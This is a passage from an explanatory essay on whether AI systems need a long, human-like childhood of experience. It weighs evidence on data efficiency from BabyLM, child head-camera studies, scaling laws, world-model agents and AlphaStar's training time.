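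That is only weak evidence against the value of teachers, since only four teams entered and corrections from a language model are a poor substitute for a parent's company. Adding pictures was no more successful. No entry in the track for text with images beat the baselines in 2024 or 2025, although the way the organizers supplied the images may have held those models back. For 2026 the organizers merged both tracks into the main ones and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

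By September 2026 Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University, was leading the Strict-Small track. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system read the literature, devised methods and ran the experiments. It restated passages more briefly and used the words this saved for additional material. Later it hid more of the clues near a missing word, so that the model had to use information from further back. For example, if a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model that has only learned to associate keys with drawers will get the key's location wrong.

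The system's best model had an overall score of 42.25 on 8 September, against 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. The overall score averages nine very different tests, so the separate results are more informative. Among the ten models that Yang and colleagues compare, accuracy on BLiMP ranged from 67 to 73 per cent. Scores on a test of everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36 to 41, where guessing would give 37.5. Scores on the test of moved objects ranged from 17 to 29, where guessing among the five options of the 2025 version would give 20. The models learned a fair amount of grammar from ten million words, but very little about what happens to objects.

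### Starting with the easy sentences

Many teams have tried to imitate childhood more directly through curriculum learning, which presents easy material before hard material, much as the sentences children hear become more complex as they grow. It was a popular approach in 2023, when Warstadt and colleagues found it largely unsuccessful, and the most popular one in 2025, when it again failed to produce the best models. Teams have ranked sentences by length, vocabulary variety and grammatical complexity, but none of these methods has consistently improved results.

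There are partial exceptions. Bazin and colleagues note that the order of the data has a substantial effect when that order depends on the model's state, for example when training favors the examples that currently influence its predictions most. Parents could not order a child's input this way. In one 2026 entry to the Strict track, a curriculum slightly lowered accuracy on BLiMP but raised the score on a supplementary set of linguistic tests by 8.5 points, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026).

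Training on what people say to children does not consistently help either. Bazin and colleagues compared GPT-2-style models trained on 4.3 million words of either conversation with children or Wikipedia, and the two got the same score on BLiMP. In another experiment, the child-like corpus did better than Wikipedia. They infer that models and children learn in different ways, because an accurate model of a child should be sensitive to the kind of speech a child hears. This makes the small models poor evidence about children. For the developmental argument, it means that a machine can learn grammar about as well from an encyclopedia as from conversation with children.

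### How much grammar they learn

The best BLiMP scores are close to human ones. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual human raters agree with the official answers about 90 per cent of the time. The organizers rewrote the testing software for 2025, so these GPT-BERT scores are not strictly comparable with the lower scores from 2026. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens, so nearly all of that extra text seems to have been unnecessary for the grammar BLiMP tests.

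But BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, and the small models do much worse on rare ones. Linguists have long been interested in how children form questions from sentences such as "the dog that is barking is hungry". The correct question moves the second "is" to the front, giving "is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who had learned the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is right. Noam Chomsky and others concluded that people must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. This is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

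In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, models trained on conversation with children tended to learn the wrong rule. On a benchmark built around such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent overall and barely beat chance on questions. Training on 50 million words did not help with the questions. Children process grammar much as adults do by about the age of five, after hearing some 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results from small language models do not refute Chomsky's argument, but do not confirm it either, because a better learning method might succeed.

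This is also firmer evidence for a gap in efficiency than the large ratios, which compare learners with different amounts of data and different skills. Here the model was trained on as many words as the child has heard, usually several times over, and is still worse at grammar.

Other abilities lag further behind. In 2025 Charpentier and colleagues singled out a study that tested whether small models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. With the invented verbs, the models made no progress during their first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve, which may be when they stop memorizing forms and start to generalize.

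For the developmental argument, the most important ability these small models lack is in-context learning. The organizers considered replacing the extra training on each (Super)GLUE task with instructions and examples in the prompt, but found that models of this size could not reliably learn that way. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times what Patel's adult has heard and read. As Frank points out, a child who has heard far less can learn a new board game at school. Small models therefore fall far short of children in the kind of flexibility that general agency requires.

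### Words from a child's point of view

A text corpus cannot teach a model which things in the world a word refers to, so some researchers have trained models on recordings from cameras that young children wore on their heads. Most use SAYCam, a collection of video from three children aged about six months to two and a half years. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that the family of one child, known as S, recorded about two hours a week, for a total of 194 hours. If S was awake for twelve hours a day, the camera recorded about 2 per cent of what S saw in those two years.

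In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of S's video, which contained about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model converts each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training uses a method called contrastive learning, which makes the lists more similar when a frame and an utterance come from the same moment and less similar when they don't. The network had no built-in knowledge of what a ball or a cat looks like, or of the fact that words name objects.

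Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four images from S's recordings and checking whether it matched the word to the right image. It did so about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67 per cent on the same test. So a small part of one child's experience was enough for the model to learn what many common nouns refer to, about as well as a model trained on vastly more data, at least in that child's surroundings.

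The result has considerable limits. The test covered 22 categories, nearly all of them visible things, and did not include verbs or abstract words. When the images showed objects on a plain background instead of in S's home, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent. The model also learned from written transcripts, whereas a baby has to pick out words from continuous sound. And it benefited from S's childhood without having to take part in it, because S chose where to look and what to pick up, and S's parents talked about what S was doing.

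A single child could also have been an unusually easy case. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) addresses this by extending the experiment to all three children, using automatic transcription to make seven times as much speech available. Models trained on each child's recordings again learned to match words with objects.

Some later work has relaxed the comparison with a child. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) drew on recordings from all three children but kept only 138 of the 478 hours. It used another pretrained model to discard clips in which the speech did not seem to match the picture. This removed many of the moments when a parent talks about something out of view. A real child has to cope with those moments, so the filtering made the model's task easier than a child's.

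Earlier models went through the SAYCam recordings in random order for hundreds of passes, while a child lives through each day once, in sequence. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) brought training closer to a child's experience with a model called BabyCL, which goes through the same recordings in a single pass from beginning to end. It still repeats some material, because it stores some earlier frames and utterances and trains on them again as new ones arrive. With the same number of training updates, BabyCL did better than other methods that process video as a stream, and came much closer than they did to matching a model that could shuffle and repeat everything. Hundreds of passes therefore seem to be mostly a convenience for this task, though some repetition is still necessary.

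Machines learn much less than people do from the same number of words, as the sceptics say. But needing more experience would delay general agency only if machines could not get enough of it, or could get it only by growing up. Neither is true for most everyday grammar and the names of some common objects, which models have learned from as much data as a child gets, without being raised. In-context learning takes billions of words with current methods, more than anyone hears in a lifetime, but developers already have that much text and can train a model on it faster than anyone could say it.

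## Why people need less data

People learn from far less text than machines do, but this supports the developmental argument only if the reason is something that a long childhood provides. Two essays from 2026 give different explanations. Patel argues that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way than current models, and that making the models larger would not change this. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong, attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons and argues that known methods could close most of the rest, usually by using more computation. The post criticises the views of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who replied underneath it.

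### What a learner already knows

People bring years of knowledge to a new task, whereas researchers often start a network from random weights. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much that knowledge helps by changing a game they had built so that players could not use it. In the game, a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what the goal was. Every version had the same underlying structure and the same shortest solution, and a new group of 120 people played each one.

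| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 minutes |
| Ladders need a zigzag sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
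| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, players died about 40 times on average and moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Others gave up, so the 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

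To check whether the new pictures made the game harder for any learner, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the objects, their meanings or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things looked different, probably because its type of network has a built-in assumption about visual similarity.

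The smaller game also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap this knowledge explains. The agent needed about 4 million key presses, while people needed 3,000 with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar textures. The unfamiliar textures therefore cut people's advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. Even with the elevenfold slowdown seen in the large game, people would still have been more than 100 times as efficient as the agent.

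Part of that remainder comes from knowledge the players kept rather than from a better way of learning. They still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the character left. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. A commenter on the post pointed to a system whose programmers gave it assumptions about objects, physics and goals, and which then learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do. Another commenter pointed out that it was not a deep learning system, but it still suggests that much of the human advantage lies in such assumptions.

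People acquire the most useful of these assumptions early. Infants have a basic notion of an object at about two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues noticed that hiding the cues that infants master first slowed adults the most. In this game, at least, people relied mainly on what they had learned or inherited by the age of two. But strong assumptions can also mislead people. In another game, they went straight to a princess and missed hidden rewards, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

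Language models get comparable assumptions from pretraining. The post says a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. Patel replies that if pretraining only made up for a missing head start, each later skill should require little extra data. Developers still buy large amounts of expert-written data for every skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language with far less teaching. The two claims are compatible, because the post describes learning within a session and Patel describes changes to the weights. Patel's evidence is also indirect, since it comes from what developers buy and not from a test that gives people and models the same lessons.

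### What evolution could supply

People could inherit some of the head start, but the genome is even smaller than Patel's figure of three gigabytes, so it has little room for a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, far too little to set the strength of each one individually.

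A genome can still contain short rules that have large effects. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, points out that some prey animals can walk and even run within hours of birth, partly because they practise movements in the womb. A human child, by contrast, cannot crawl for the first 5,000 hours.

The LessWrong post describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a language model first on grids of cells that change according to randomly chosen rules, and then on text. The grids contained no human knowledge, but to predict them the model had to work out each rule from what came before. Training on about 160 million tokens of this material made later training 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and helped more than training on ten times as much ordinary web text did. A few lines of code can generate such grids, so a small genome could plausibly provide something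 similar. But a 1.6-fold speedup is tiny compared with the gap between how much data models and people need.

Evolution may also have supplied rewards, which would fit Marblestone's suggestion about inborn loss functions. The best evidence comes from game-playing agents rewarded for curiosity. Agents long failed at Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random moves hardly ever earn points. Agent57, whose designers rewarded it for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. The post concludes that rewards probably matter, but that developers might need an expensive search to reproduce the more peculiar human ones. According to the post, Byrnes doubts that rewards account for much of the gap.

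It is harder to argue that the brain has a better learning rule. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and the brain almost certainly does something else. Researchers have proposed many rules that brain cells could follow, but Gwern reports that all of them train artificial networks no better than backpropagation, and often worse. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". This evidence is about how to adjust individual connections, so the brain could still be better organised as a whole, which is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

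Children inherit whatever evolution supplies; they don't acquire it by growing up. To the extent that this inheritance explains why people need less data than AI systems, developers need to find a substitute for it, and the length of childhood can't be used to estimate how long that will take.

### Whether the senses make up the difference

Children take in much more information through sight and touch than through words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours, and found that a four-year-old has received over 1,000 terabytes of visual data, 57 times the 20 terabytes of text in a large training set. The post lowers this estimate because measurements on guinea pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure, and because the two eyes see nearly the same scene. On this lower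 estimate, a child receives about 300 terabytes by the age of twelve, still some 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

At the post's rate of four bits a token, those 300 terabytes equal 600 trillion tokens. Patel estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses up to adulthood, which is thousands of times lower. They disagree mainly about how much of the sensory data is redundant. Gwern sides with Patel on this point, because the useful content of an image seems to amount to a few hundred or thousand tokens.

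People born blind are just as capable as sighted people, except at tasks that require sight, so the volume of visual data cannot be what makes people intelligent. This comparison does not depend on the unit used to measure data. Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data that reaches the brain, though he gives the figure from memory and says the right way to calculate it is controversial. If he is right, a child born blind receives less than a hundredth of the data that a sighted child does.

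This argument is strong for vision but weaker for the senses in general. The post's guess is that hearing, touch and the sense of movement might together carry about as much information as the eyes. If so, a blind child still receives a great deal of information. People who are deaf and blind can also handle objects and feel the results of their actions. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful for children who grow up among fluent signers, since a sign language is a complete language.

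Even if sensory experience mattered a lot, developers could supply it as video or robot data. Gwern notes that adding images and sound has not greatly changed how fast language models improve with data. Pretrained language models have helped robots, but robot data has not helped with other tasks.

People may need less data because they choose what they experience, which is a more promising explanation than the amount they experience. A child can ask about exactly what puzzles them, and in theory a few well-chosen examples can teach as much as a vast number of random ones. Gwern doubts that children choose so well, because they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. These are casual observations, though, and repetition may help children in ways that are hard to see.

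### Whether larger models would need less data

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain may be larger than any current model. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion connections with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model, a factor of 20. The post uses 150 trillion connections and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, a factor of 15. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one connection, but Patel argues that size could not close the gap in data efficiency anyway.

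The argument rests on a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

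Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget a 1 per cent larger model has to make do with about 1 per cent less data. The larger model lowers the loss by about 0.01 × a × A/N^a, and the smaller dataset raises it by about 0.01 × b × B/D^b. At the best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, the two effects cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, and therefore A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b

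The part of the loss above E is then (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. With unlimited parameters, the term A/N^a disappears. A smaller dataset D′ gives the same loss as before if

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, and therefore D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.84^3.51, or 8.5, which is close to Patel's "~10".

Others have since estimated the constants again. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the first fit had stopped before reaching the best values. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) contains another fit to the original data, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and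 colleagues, 2026) used two newer sets of runs. It also proposed a formula in which size and data interact, and the derivation above works for that formula too.

| Fit | a | b | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, 2022 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Corrected fit, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| New fit to the original data, 2026 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |
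| Different text, 2023 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Farseer runs, original formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Farseer runs, interacting formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Meta's runs, original formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Meta's runs, interacting formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel is right that other constants would not change the conclusion. If a and b were equal, both would have to be as low as 0.1 for unlimited parameters to cut the data needed by a factor of 1,000. A brain-sized model would reduce it less than one with unlimited parameters. With the corrected constants, making a model 20 times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of about four.

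The estimated saving depends more on the starting point than on the constants. Developers often train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because small models are cheap to run. Some use 2,000 tokens per parameter, where the corrected fit recommends about 20. Starting from that ratio, the same algebra gives a saving of about 180 times. That is much more than Patel allows, but it would still leave current models using at least several hundred times as much data as people.

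All of these figures rely on a formula that is least reliable for a huge model with little data, which is the case Patel applies it to. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted worst for the runs with the least data per parameter. *Skaling* reports that its errors grow as model size and data get further out of balance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse with further extrapolation.

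Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested the question more directly. They limited their models to 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a person's first eighteen years. With ordinary settings, larger models eventually did worse because they memorised the text. Kim and colleagues prevented this by penalising large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual, and the loss then fell steadily as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. They estimate that a standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the averaged predictions of an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. This is also an extrapolation, from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, but it is consistent with the formula's result that size alone reduces the data needed by less than a factor of ten.

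Patel then infers that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". This does not quite follow, because the formula estimates how much text a huge model would need to predict words as well as a frontier model does. People never predict words that well, and Gwern notes that even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than they do. Nobody knows how little data a brain-sized network would need to match what people can do.

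Gwern thinks the answer might be very little. Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and then, much later in training, suddenly begin to solve new ones. Gwern suggests that brains depend on a similar jump. On this view, brains have far more connections than their data requires, and they keep making big changes and forgetting details until they arrive at a general solution. This would explain why people remember so little text and yet understand it well. Kim and colleagues' result partly fits the idea, because their large models also needed strong pressure against memorising. But those models had at most seven parameters per token, while the brain has about 500,000 connections for each word in Patel's estimate.

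Gwern's explanation is the most favourable to the developmental argument, because the network it describes would have to learn in a long series of steps that developers could not easily split among many machines. Gwern also points out that intelligent animals, including primates, elephants and some birds, tend to have long childhoods. Even so, the network's steps are steps of computation, which faster chips would shorten. Nobody has yet tested the idea by training a network of that size in this way.

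### Practising in imagination

A learner can also need less real experience if it learns to predict what its actions will do and then practises on those predictions. Most language model training does not work this way, because its reinforcement learning relies on real attempts at a task.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) shows how much data the method can save. Its agent learns a model of a game that predicts the next state, the reward and the likely future score. Before each move, the agent samples some possible actions, simulates them in the model and repeatedly narrows them to the most promising. It then trains itself to prefer the action the search selected. It also reruns the search on past situations with its newest model, so it can learn from the same move more than once.

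The researchers tested the agent on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference score is 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It had no childhood experience or earlier knowledge of games to draw on. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) reported that its predecessor, EfficientZero, was the first agent whose mean and median scores exceeded the human reference after two hours of play. DQN, an early deep learning agent, got similar averages with 500 times as much play. Better methods alone had therefore cut the experience needed several hundredfold within a few years.

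Despite this average, EfficientZero V2 failed badly at some games. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26, and two of those, *Breakout* and *Demon Attack*, account for about two-fifths of the total used to calculate the average. On *Private Eye* it scored 100 points against nearly 70,000 for the human player, and on *Freeway* it scored nothing. According to the post, the agent does well at fast games with frequent points. It does badly at games where a player has to explore for a long time before earning any, which is where a person's knowledge of what keys and doors are for is most useful.

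Minecraft shows similar progress and a similar gap between programs and people. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, which practised on its own predictions and was the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a curriculum. Every copy found one within 100 million steps, or nearly two months of continuous play at 20 steps a second.

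Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained it to predict video of other people playing, then to imitate their actions and predict rewards, and finally had it practise by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, with a hundredth of the data an earlier OpenAI agent used. Its training was close to the upbringing that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought hopeless, in which a child is strapped to a chair with only films to learn from, except that Dreamer 4 could also practise inside its predictions.

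Dreamer 4 still needed about 2,500 hours of recordings to learn one game. The recordings showed people who already knew how to play, so the agent benefited from what those players had learned. The post concedes that nobody has built a world model broad enough to train a language model this way. Programming tasks have less need for one, because running a program often takes less compute than predicting its result.

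Language models can also get more out of the text they have. Repeating a dataset up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. In another method the post describes, a model learned to write new documents related to those in its training set. Training on these along with the originals gave up to 60 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text.

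Byrnes thinks such methods are irrelevant to comparing machines with people. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, learned from 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still count the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person who plays chess in their head stops paying attention to the room, so imagined practice takes up time that could have gone to real experience. A commenter suggested that people might run much faster simulations unconsciously, but Byrnes finds this implausible. He has a good point about how brains differ from machines, but real experience matters more for forecasting, because developers can run imagined games in parallel, while a person can play only one at a time.

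### One gap, opposite forecasts

Byrnes agrees with the post that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with all of a self-driving system's training data. But he argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in thirty hours, even after the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If one could, he says, somebody would already have used it. He concludes that the brain has a better way of learning that researchers have yet to discover. The post replies that a system that could learn this quickly might be too large to run in a car.

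Byrnes also expects the missing algorithm to need little computation. He guesses that "one consumer gaming GPU", a chip sold for video games, would be enough to train and run a machine with human-level intelligence. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does, and only partly on the data gap. According to the post, the guess is too low by at least a factor of 1,000, because most known ways to save data use more computation.

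Bouchard agrees that current methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that AGI is far away because nobody knows how to supply it. The post originally called the two views nearly opposite, but its author reworded the passage after Byrnes replied that they sounded compatible to him. Both think AGI needs a new idea. They disagree about how soon someone will have it and how quickly AGI would follow, and the size of the data gap doesn't answer either question.

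A commenter on the post suggested that the delay might be short, because someone could invent a working prototype at any time and developers could then scale it up within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks during 2025. Bouchard could reply that researchers have known about the gap for years without closing it. That is a reasonable ground for expecting a delay, but its length would depend on how long the discovery takes, which has no connection with the twenty years a person takes to grow up.

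## Practice that has to happen in real time

Even if someone discovered a way for machines to learn as efficiently as people do, a supporter of the developmental argument could reply that the machines would still have to practise, and that some practice cannot be hurried. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the most exact version of this argument and include a date.

### From 2043 to 2073

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides its forecast into ten events that would all have to happen by 2043, and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened. One of the ten is that developers find a way to train machines faster than people learn.

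People learn by making one attempt after another, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call sequential reinforcement learning. They estimate that complex skilled work takes 20 to 30 years of it, and that a faster computer cannot shorten that time. They expected computers powerful enough for human-scale models to appear only shortly before 2043, so a machine that learned as people do could not start learning until then. Adding 30 years gives their date of 2073.

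Under this argument, a skill is a tree of smaller skills, and learners can save time by exploring many branches at once. Only a long branch, where each step builds on the last, takes its full time.

They thought even a 40 per cent chance of finding a general way round the problem might be too high. Simulation would be hard because jobs are so varied and reality is difficult to imitate. Recording people at work might require cameras in many workplaces, or even sensors on workers' bodies, which people might refuse.

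They also asked whether anyone would bother to look for a shortcut if ordinary teaching was certain to work within a generation. That is their weakest reason for doubt, since a company that waited thirty years would lose to any rival that didn't. A better reason is that programs that learned games by playing them had outdone those that only studied records of human games. Most jobs have no simulator to practise in, and some, such as counselling children at a summer camp, have hardly any records either. Even if they had been certain that developers would find a shortcut, their overall forecast would have risen only from 0.4 to 1 per cent.

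An early critic objected that AI would probably transform the economy while it was still much worse than people at learning quickly. A machine that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person can still do the job after that practice. The critic also questioned the thirty-year figure, since people learn most physical skills within ten years and can operate unfamiliar machinery after tens of hours. Research on software and computer hardware can run at perhaps ten times human speed, so a machine could complete a researcher's twenty years of education in two and then help automate everything else.

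Sanders agreed with much of this, including that early general systems would be expensive and uneven. But he replied that contact with the real world would remain a bottleneck, and that it would matter more the later the algorithms arrived. A learner that existed in 2010 could have finished thirty years of practice before a 2043 deadline, but one invented in 2038 would have only five years to train.

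The critic is right that a slow learner can be very useful, so the thirty years are a constraint only if developers cannot supply the practice faster.

### How training shortens the calendar

Developers already save time by training on recorded text. A model's prediction about one passage doesn't change the next passage, so thousands of chips can process different passages at once. Each chip computes how the weights should change to improve its own predictions. The chips then average these changes and apply the result to every copy of the model. They can also make all the predictions within a passage at once, because the text already contains each correct next word.

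At Patel's rate of 11.7 million words a year, a person would need about 2.8 million years to get through the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its largest V4 model. A 100-day training run would get through them at 3.8 million tokens a second. The text also contains the results of other people's practice. Someone reading a cookbook, for example, can learn how soufflés turn out without waiting for one to bake.

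Trial and error takes little time when attempts require few resources and a program can score them. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, about 1,360 games a second. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that this was possible because a move in a computer game requires almost no resources and a simple function can identify the winner. Computer-checkable proofs and many programming tasks have the same two advantages.

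A trained model is a file, so later machines can use a copy instead of repeating the training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes from this that even if machines always needed a hundred times as much data as people, they could replace workers quickly, because a second copy requires only the computation to run it.

To convert experience into calendar time, one needs to know both how much practice the learner needs in total and how much of it has to happen in sequence. Let E be the total practice in hours, n the number of copies and s the speed of the practice relative to real life. Let k be the number of rounds that have to follow one another, and h the hours each round takes in real life. The training time T is then at least

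T = the larger of E/(n × s) and (k × h)/s

Suppose that learning to make a perfect soufflé takes a million attempts of one hour each. With one oven, this takes 114 years. With 10,000 ovens, each oven bakes 100 soufflés, and the work takes just over four days. But if the recipe needs 10,000 corrections, each based on the result of the one before, it will take 10,000 hours, or 1.1 years, no matter how many ovens there are.

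The early critic thought existing methods needed about 10,000 sequential rounds, with most of the computation going into parallel attempts within each round. The table shows the shortest possible training time for that many rounds, and for a much more efficient learner, when nothing can speed up the result.

| Wait for each result | 100 rounds in sequence | 10,000 rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
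| 1 minute | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 1.1 years |
| 1 day | 100 days | 27 years |
| 1 month | 8 years | 833 years |

On these assumptions, a machine that waits a day for each result needs about as long as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared, and one that waits a month never becomes competent. But a person who waits a month for each result sees only about 480 in a forty-year career, so people who are good at such jobs must have learned mostly from colleagues, from records of earlier cases and from skills they already had. A machine can use the records too, though it may need more of them.

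### How much AlphaStar practised

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Bouchard used as an example of slow learning, combined most of these methods. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). At about ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years of play. Imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked human players.

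They then set up a league of twelve agents that learned by playing. Three were main agents, one for each StarCraft race. The other nine looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so that a main agent could not succeed with a strategy that one clever opponent would defeat. The league regularly saved copies of its members as future opponents, almost 900 by the end. The main agents ranked above 99.5 per cent of human players after 27 days and above 99.8 per cent after 44.

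Accounts of how much the league played differ widely. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives 60,000 years without explaining the figure, and the LessWrong post gives 13,300. Vinyals and colleagues do not state a total, but they publish enough detail to estimate one. The central computer for each agent processed about 50,000 decisions a second and used each decision twice, which leaves 25,000 new ones. On average, a decision covered 0.369 seconds of the game. The total for the league is therefore

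12 agents × 25,000 decisions a second × 0.369 seconds × 44 days = 13,300 years

This is also how the post arrives at its figure. The table compares it with other ways of counting.

| Way of counting | Years of play |
|---|---|
| One agent, new decisions only | 1,100 |
| All twelve agents, new decisions only | 13,300 |
| All 192,000 simultaneous matches, if they ran at normal speed | 23,100 |
| All twelve agents, with every decision counted twice | 26,700 |

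None of these comes near 60,000, so 13,300 is the better figure. Oriol Vinyals, one of the lead researchers, gave a much lower number when he told the games site Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar had played for roughly 200 human years. That is less than a fifth of a single agent's total, and may refer to one agent in an earlier version.

Bouchard's imaginary professional plays for 23 years. The whole league played about 570 times as much as that, not 2,500 times. A single agent played only 48 times as much, and that is the fairer comparison. The agent depended on its opponents' practice, but so does a human professional, and nobody adds the opponents' hours to the professional's own. The gap in efficiency is still real, because the 23 years are a deliberate overestimate and the agent had also studied recorded games.

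AlphaStar saved time by learning from many matches at once, not by playing fast. Each agent had 16,000 matches running in parallel, and on these figures a match ran at a little over half normal speed. At that speed, 44 days had room for about 3,700 games played one after another, which a person playing eight hours a day could finish in eleven weeks. The computers that ran the matches fetched the latest version of the network every ten seconds, so each match benefited from what the agent had learned in all the others.

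The experiment also bears on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main reason for pessimism, that practice beats recordings. In a smaller version of the experiment, an agent that only imitated people reached a rating of 936, while the full method, which combined imitation with practice, reached 1,540. An agent that practised without any human data reached only 149, well below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. Practice in simulation therefore improved on what the agent learned from recordings but achieved little without them, which is encouraging for developers who want to use the two together.

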